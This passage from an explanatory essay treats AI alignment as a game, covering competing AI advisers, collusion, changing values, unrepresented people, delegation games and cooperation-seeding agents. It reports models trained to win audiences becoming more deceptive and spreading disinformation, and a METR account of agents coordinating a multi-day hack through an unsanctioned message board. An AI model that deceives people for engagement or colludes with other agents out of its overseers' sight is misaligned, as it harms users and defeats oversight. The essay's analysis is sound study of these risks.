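where b is a bias on which they are opposed and s is one they share. Equal weights remove b, but any weights that add up to 1 leave the whole of s. If s is the same for every action, the constant c removes it. If it favours some actions over others, nothing does.

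For example, suppose both companies sell the same drug, so neither cares whose version the doctor prescribes. Both still add 0.3 to prescribing it rather than waiting, and half the patients need it.

| Patient and action | Doctor | Either company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs the drug, prescribe | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Needs the drug, wait | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't need it, prescribe | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Doesn't need it, wait | 0.6 | 0.6 |

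If neither model reveals anything, the doctor prescribes to everyone, which gives her a utility of 0.55 and each company 0.85. An honest model would raise her utility to 0.6 but lower both companies' to 0.75, so neither has a reason to deploy one. Adding a hundred companies with the same bias would not change this. Even with the best value of c, ε would still be 0.15, and the theorems would guarantee the doctor only 0.3, which is less than she gets by ignoring the models.

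The question is therefore whether real models err in different directions. Collina and colleagues show that independent errors do cancel. If each model's utility equals the user's on average, with independent random errors, then the simple average of k models meets the condition with probability at least 1 − δ once

k > ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²).

With three possible actions, 1,000 kinds of case, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,340 models. A million kinds of case would take only about 3,700, but both figures are far larger than the number of AI companies. The film experiment suggests that an average with well-chosen weights may need far fewer models than a simple average.

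Reworded prompts are a weak test of independence. In the ethics experiment, GPT-4.1-mini played both the user and all 100 imperfect copies, so its built-in biases were part of the target and didn't count as errors. Collina and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating both experiments with rewordings of six quite different personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and an action-film fan, and got similar results. But they chose those personas to be different, and companies that train on the same internet data may not produce such variety. The survey test is more relevant because it compares real people with different language models.

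Studies of factual errors give some reason for concern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If all models had equally large errors, and the correlation between each pair was 0.75, averaging the forecasts of any number of models would reduce the typical error by at most 13%. However, forecasting exaggerates the problem, because when something surprising happens, even excellent forecasters who worked separately will all have been wrong in the same direction.

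*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial, and larger for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These are mistakes of fact and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about values. But they suggest that adding better models to the market might not add much diversity.

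### Collusion

In an equilibrium, no company can gain by acting alone, but companies might act together. If the condition holds exactly, any deal that makes every company better off than honest advice does must also make the user better off, because it raises the companies' weighted average. For example, if the two drug makers agreed to deploy uninformative models and split the patients evenly, each would get 0.65, less than the 0.75 it gets when both models are honest.

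Side payments can change this when the weights are unequal. Suppose utilities are profits, and the user's utility is three quarters of company 1's plus one quarter of company 2's. A deal that lowers company 1's profit by 0.1 and raises company 2's by 0.2 makes the user worse off by 0.025. It also raises the companies' joint profit by 0.1, so company 2 can pay company 1 to accept it. All of this assumes that each model does what its company wants, which would fail if models coordinated against their operators.

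### Users who cannot judge the models

The theorems assume that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "highly stylized" and depends on computationally implausible behaviour. They call for protocols that demand less of the participants.

Competition can make models worse if users can't tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences.

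| Setting | Gain from training | Side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that a company can win a user only by serving her better, whereas these models competed to please an audience. But people may choose chatbots more the way that audience did than the way the theorems assume. A hospital could reduce the danger by comparing how patients fare under each model over several months. The models would then compete on whatever the hospital measured, so a trial that recorded only how patients felt the next day would reward models that prescribe strong painkillers.

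### Many users

The original model has one user, or many users with identical values. In the 2026 follow-up, Collina and colleagues let users' values differ and find that the outcome depends on whether companies can give each user a different AI model.

Suppose company 1 gains 1 point if user 1 gets the right answer and 2 points if user 2 learns nothing and gives up. Company 2 gains the same points with the users swapped. If each company must offer the same model to everyone, informing one user informs both, which earns a company 1 point instead of 2, so both companies stay silent and neither user learns anything. With personalised models, company 1 can inform only user 1 and company 2 only user 2. Both users then get the right answer, and each company gets 1 point.

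Here both companies would benefit from collusion even without side payments, since they would rather return to silence and get 2 points each. The follow-up's theorem for personalised models again assumes that companies act alone. It requires only some of the companies to meet a version of the weighted-average condition, so newcomers with other motives can't undo the benefit.

A shared model can also serve everyone if the companies' utilities are weighted sums of the users' utilities, which is a stricter condition. In survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as companies, the errors for this condition were 30% to 40% larger. Some groups were also consistently harder to match than others, so the benefits of competition might be unequal.

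### Whose values competition serves

In negotiation, agents with different values look for an outcome they can all accept, whereas in competition the target is one user's fixed values and no agent has a veto. Suppose agents C and S from the hospital example became rival advisers to the hospital. As in the earlier aggregation example, weighting their values equally favours the threat rule, while counting C's values three times favours "never disclose", which S would refuse in a negotiation. The weighted-average condition holds exactly in both cases, so competition would lead the hospital to whichever rule its weights favour.

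So competition can help a hospital act on its values, but the hospital has to decide how much confidentiality matters before the competition starts. It also matters who counts as the user. If patients chose the assistant, companies would compete to serve patients, and a patient who was planning to hurt someone would have good reason to choose a model that never disclosed anything. The person in danger isn't a customer and doesn't choose a model, whereas in the negotiation S represented that person and could refuse.

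## Where the comparison of alignment to a game breaks down

The fifth premise of the argument for value negotiation is that what the agents agree on is good for the people concerned. Bargaining theory can't establish this, because it starts from an existing description of the game, which lists the players, the outcomes they can reach and each player's utility for each outcome. If the description leaves something out, the agents can solve the game well and still harm people.

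Treating alignment as a game relies on four assumptions:

- The players' values stay fixed.
- Some player represents every person affected.
- An equilibrium among the agents is good for their principals.
- Agents that agree with one another are aligned with the people they serve.

### Values that change during the conversation

The hospital example fixes C's utilities for the three disclosure rules at 10, 7 and 0, but real people's priorities often change as they talk, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions named no values and told them not to recommend an action, yet the conversations temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards values that concern oneself rather than others. If patients briefed their agent just after such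 a conversation, it might negotiate for priorities they no longer held a week later.

The values that a language model expresses also depend on how someone asks. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models. They told the model that the user came from a certain country, told it to play a person from that country, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. The wording often changed the answers substantially, though not always towards those of real people. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction was the most reliable way to move answers closer to real ones. An agent told to play a patient may therefore represent patients less well than one asked what patients would say, although the study compared countries rather than interest groups.

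Even a stable ranking may not be enough for bargaining. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked 50 outcomes in mostly the same order whether they were writing, say, a news article or a video script, but that the rates at which they traded one outcome against another changed by large factors. The hospital's shared objective counted 30 silenced patients as equal to one person hurt. If a change of task doubled that figure to 60, the assistant would switch from the threat rule to "always disclose", even though it would still rank the separate harms in the same order. An agent's stated values may also be a poor guide to how it argues, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones.

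Game theory can accommodate some of this. If a patient drops an objection after learning that warnings are rare, their beliefs have changed, but their values may not have. Developers can also hold an agent's prompt constant, test the agent on the task it will perform, and treat the same model in another context as a different player.

The harder case is a negotiation that changes the values it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose S persuades C's patients to value "always disclose" at 6 instead of 0. The Nash solution then moves from the threat rule to "always disclose". The deal is worth 6 to the patients by their new values, well above their fallback of 2, but it is worth 0 by their old values, which means they should have refused it.

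The utilities don't show which values should count. The patients may have changed their values after listening to someone whom a warning would have saved, which is a reason to trust the new values, or because S wore them down, which is a reason to distrust them. The utility is 6 in either case. A cautious hospital could accept only deals that beat the fallback under both the old and the new values. The threat rule would pass this test, but the test would also slow down changes that people have good reason to make.

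### People without a player

S is in the hospital's negotiation only because someone decided to include it. Suppose the hospital instead invites C and the doctors' agent, D, from the voting example. D's utilities are 6 for "never disclose", 0 for the threat rule and 10 for "always disclose", and its fallback utility is 1.

C and D settle on "never disclose", which gives them 10 and 6. This is the Nash solution to their game, and no other deal would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. But the people a patient might hurt get 0 by S's values, less than the 1 they would get if the talks failed. In the earlier invented figures, if the hospital chooses this rule over the threat rule, ten people are hurt over ten years instead of four.

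| Who negotiates | Nash solution | Utility by S's values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C and D | "Never" in all cases | 0 |
| C and D, who must leave outsiders no worse off than without a deal | "Never" in 90% of cases, "always" in 10% | 1 |
| C, D and S | "Never" in about 52% of cases, "always" in about 48% | 4.8 |

The *Tarasoff* ruling, in the second row, sets a legal minimum. It gives therapists a duty towards people who take no part in the therapy, and a therapist and a patient can't agree to ignore it. A minimum like this protects outsiders from the worst deals, but to get a share of the gains, they need someone who can refuse a deal on their behalf.

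Adding the missing player works when designers know who is missing. But people at risk from a patient usually don't know they are at risk, so they can't instruct S or notice that it represents them badly. The hospital would have to decide what they want, and it has its own interests. Each new player with a veto also makes deadlock more likely. Players who would do well without an agreement keep their advantage, so a weak group may gain little from joining.

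A measure of misalignment in groups makes the choice of players easier to see. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment on an issue as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group have incompatible goals. The agents can be people, AI systems or both. Suppose 60 patients want "never disclose" and 40 people at risk want "always disclose". The probability that a random pair disagrees is

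2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.48.

If the hospital counts only the patients, the score is 0. Nobody's goals have changed, but the conflict has disappeared from the measurement.

The full version also allows goals to conflict partly and gives more weight to issues that agents care about. In one example, Kierans and colleagues compare a shopper, a shop and the shop's recommendation system, using numbers they chose themselves. For groceries, the shopper's goal is convenience at a low price, the shop's is profit and the system's is large orders. The researchers assume that these goals seldom conflict, so the misalignment score is 0.09. The score rises to 0.42 for household goods because the shopper wants to avoid impulse buying. Without the shopper, it would drop to 0.25.

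The measure is useful because developers who apply it must say which people and issues they mean when they call a system aligned. But averaging across issues can hide a serious conflict. In a second example, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the researchers score eight kinds of incident, from hitting the pedestrian to running a red light. For one car and one pedestrian whose goals conflict completely, hitting the pedestrian would score 0.70 on its own. The average over all eight is only 0.21, because the pedestrian cares little about most of the others. The measure also doesn't cover whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for the agent itself, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, so a group that unanimously pursues a disastrous goal gets a perfect score of 0.

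### Loyal agents and bad equilibria

Even when everyone has a loyal agent, the agents can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose two patients use AI assistants to book appointments at the same clinic. Each assistant can describe its user's condition honestly or exaggerate how urgent it is. The first number in each pair is the first user's utility.

| | Second assistant is honest | Second assistant exaggerates |
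| --- | --- | --- |
| First assistant is honest | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| First assistant exaggerates | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exaggerating raises a user's utility from 3 to 4 if the other assistant is honest, and from 0 to 1 if the other assistant exaggerates too. Two perfectly loyal assistants will therefore both exaggerate, and making them more loyal can't help because they are already acting in their users' interests. The clinic then can't tell which patient's case is more urgent, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both assistants were honest.

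*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, gives a way to distinguish this failure from ordinary misalignment. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their principals. A control problem arises when an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, and a cooperation problem arises when the agents work badly together. Either problem can come from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability.

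The first example is mainly a control problem. Two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beachfront road, and they cause congestion if they choose the same one.

| Car 1's road | Car 2's road | Utility to the cars | Utility to their passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | Motorway | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Motorway | Beachfront | (6, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Beachfront | Motorway | (2, 6) | (4, 6) |
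| Beachfront | Beachfront | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and their passengers get utilities of 2 and 3. If car 1 had its own passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront road, and the passengers would get 4 and 6, the most each can get. Aligning one agent with its principal solves the problem here, but it has no effect in the case of the two booking assistants.

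Sourbut and colleagues prove that cooperation can fail almost as badly as possible even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays perfectly. We can see this by changing the booking payoffs to (99, 99) for mutual honesty, (100, 0) when only one assistant exaggerates, and (1, 1) when both do. The only equilibrium is still for both to exaggerate, so each user gets 1 point instead of the 99 that mutual honesty would have given them.

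They also prove that this can happen when the agents' preferences are nearly identical. The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle, helps explain how. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If they name the same number, both receive that number. Both would like the numbers to be high. But if both plan to say 100, either can get 101 by saying 99, and the same reasoning applies at every lower number until both say 2.

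To see how the four factors affect principals in less extreme cases, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one factor while holding the others at 0.9 out of 1. Principals did better as any of the factors improved. Alignment mattered more than ability in these games, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games. But random games can't show how often real agents will face a dilemma. Also, in the formal model, each principal has exactly one agent, so it doesn't cover a company whose AI advises both the patient and the clinic.

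Even fully aligned, capable and cooperative agents might not maximize the total welfare of their principals. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that the outcome will be Pareto-efficient. If one agent expresses its user's preferences on a larger numerical scale, that user will get more weight in the agents' total. This is another form of the problem of choosing weights for a shared objective.

Supporters of negotiation can reply that the prisoner's dilemma is a reason to let agents negotiate. If the two booking assistants could sign a binding agreement, they would both promise to be honest and get (3, 3). Sourbut and colleagues similarly argue that agents with better means of cooperating would not be in a true prisoner's dilemma. This is a good reply, but it depends on enforcement. If the clinic can't detect exaggeration, each assistant can sign the agreement and then break it.

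### Agreement that the principals reject

In the booking example, the assistants fail to cooperate when their users would like them to, but agents can also cooperate when their users would want them to stop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of another company. Agents can agree for reasons unrelated to the people they act for, and no negotiation among them will remove a bias they all share.

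It can also be unclear whose interests a cooperative agent serves. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether one trained agent could make others more cooperative, using the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Rounds 5, 8 and 10 count three, five and ten times as much.

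The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperation written by a stronger model, Kimi-K2. They then placed one or more copies of the trained model, called seeds, in teams of models without this training. In scenarios not used in training, teams with no seeds cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. This rose to 62.2% with one seed and 95.6% with five.

The seeds influenced their teams through argument. When the researchers let them announce their votes but give no reasons, a team with one seed cooperated only 38% of the time. Training on general reasoning instead of cooperation helped little, even when all five agents received it. After teams with three seeds had reached full cooperation, the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents, and cooperation fell only to 82.5%. But the teams could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been repeating what had worked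 rather than following a principle they had adopted.

Whether this helped the team depends on its rival. According to the paper's appendix, the rival team in the main experiments always defected. The next table gives the payoffs in an ordinary round against such a rival.

| The team's choice | Team | Rival | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Defect | −3 | −3 | −6 |

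Each time the seed persuades its team to cooperate, the team loses 3 extra points and the rival gains 9. A team that cooperated throughout the game would lose 150 points instead of 75. At least one other test must have used a less hostile rival, because teams that cooperated half the time produced a combined score of 0, which is impossible if the rival always defects. Cooperation could benefit both teams if the rival reciprocates.

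Hsing and colleagues score cooperation and the two teams' combined points, and the seeds did well by that standard. Some of the agents also had instructions to pursue these goals. In a trade scenario, each agent advises one nation, but its main objective is the economic welfare of both nations together. According to the briefing, if the agent's nation keeps its markets open while the other imposes tariffs, the agent's nation loses 150,000 jobs and the other gains 300,000. If both impose tariffs, each loses 100,000. When the other nation imposes tariffs, keeping markets open therefore leaves the agent's nation with 50,000 fewer jobs than retaliating would, and the other nation with 400,000 more. An adviser to both nations should recommend keeping markets open, but workers who thought the adviser represented only them would have reason to object.

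The training also removed a form of protection. The researchers discarded examples that reasoned in terms of retaliation and rewarded teams for continuing to cooperate after the rival exploited them. An agent that cooperates only while its partner does would protect its principal better, though it might not restore cooperation after a misunderstanding.

The same method can also spread defection. When the researchers trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among copies of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the team's cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. So one party's agent could change how the other parties' agents vote, in either direction, without those parties knowing. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that spreading cooperation isn't good if the cooperative norm is harmful.

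The remedy for this problem is to ask the people the agents represent. Agents could negotiate a draft that takes effect only after those people approve it. That seems practical for a hospital policy. But for thousands of small decisions a day, people would have to approve general limits in advance, and agents could still reach bad agreements within those limits.

### When person and machine share one payoff

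Another way to model alignment removes the conflict between the person and the AI system. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The human knows what determines the payoff, and the robot has to find out. Because they share the payoff, they have nothing to bargain over, and the difficulty is communicating what determines it.

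They illustrate this with a human and a robot that make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49.

| What the human makes | What the robot infers and makes | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two paperclips | The human prefers paperclips, so 90 paperclips | 46.9 |
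| One of each | The human values both about equally, so 50 of each | 51 |

On their own, two paperclips are worth 0.02 points more than one of each, but by choosing one of each, the human teaches the robot something worth about 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot weren't there is not, in general, the best way to teach it. A robot that shares the human's payoff also has a reason to learn, even if no one instructs it to.

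This model describes an assistant with one user better than bargaining does. In the model, misalignment comes entirely from what the robot doesn't know, whereas an employee has wishes of their own that an employer has to satisfy or work around. But the model assumes that the robot has no goals that conflict with the human's. This is difficult to ensure, since training may leave an AI system with goals that differ from its user's. The model also treats the human's preferences as fixed, so it shares the first assumption of the game view.

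Bargaining returns when the assistant has several users. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns what several people want by watching them and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. The impossibility theorems about voting apply again, and a person may mislead the robot to get more of its help.

In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) find a case in which people reveal their preferences honestly. The people first work for themselves, and the robot learns from what they choose. To mislead the robot, they would have to choose work that rewards them less. If a large enough share of the total reward comes from their own work, they would lose more by doing this than they could gain.

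That condition will probably be harder to meet as machines do more of the work. In the office supplies example, the human's own items are worth at most 2, while the robot's can be worth up to 90. If a second user were competing for the robot's help, a user who gave a false demonstration would lose little compared with what they might gain.

### Changing the rules

The game view is most useful for finding out why well-meaning agents produce a bad result and which change would prevent it. In the booking example, the payoffs show that the clinic has at least two options besides enforcing an agreement.

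One is a penalty for exaggerating. Any penalty of more than 1 point makes honesty the better choice, whatever the other assistant does. With a penalty of 2 points, an assistant that exaggerates gets its user 2 points instead of 3 if the other assistant is honest, and −1 instead of 0 if the other assistant also exaggerates.

The other option is to make each assistant care somewhat about the other user. Suppose an assistant gives 70% of its weight to its own user and 30% to the other. If the other assistant is honest, honesty scores 3 and exaggeration scores 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. If the other assistant exaggerates, honesty scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and exaggeration scores 1. Honesty scores higher in both cases, so both assistants will be honest, and each user gets 3 instead of 1 even though their assistants are less loyal. But if only one user has such an assistant, that user gets 0 and the other gets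 4. Neither user has a reason to switch alone, so the clinic would have to require both to switch.

Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues adjust this kind of sharing automatically in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*. One of their examples has four drivers who each want the shortest trip from S to E. Two roads each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on that road, and two others always take 45 minutes. Each route combines one road of each kind.

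With two drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city adds a free shortcut that connects the two roads that slow down with traffic. Every driver uses it, and everyone takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would take 85. This is Braess's paradox, and closing the shortcut would save everyone 15 minutes without changing any driver's goal.

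Sharing rewards can't produce every result a designer might want. Kwon and colleagues prove that in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents can't reach some combinations of actions by redistributing their losses alone. When all the agents have the same goal, mixing their rewards changes nothing, so a group that agrees on the wrong goal will keep pursuing it.

The same kind of analysis can also help the hospital if someone writes down what the rule does to people outside the negotiation. Once the table for C and D includes a column for the people at risk, it shows that they lose from "never disclose" and have no way to refuse it. The hospital can then give S a veto, or set a minimum that C and D can't bargain away.
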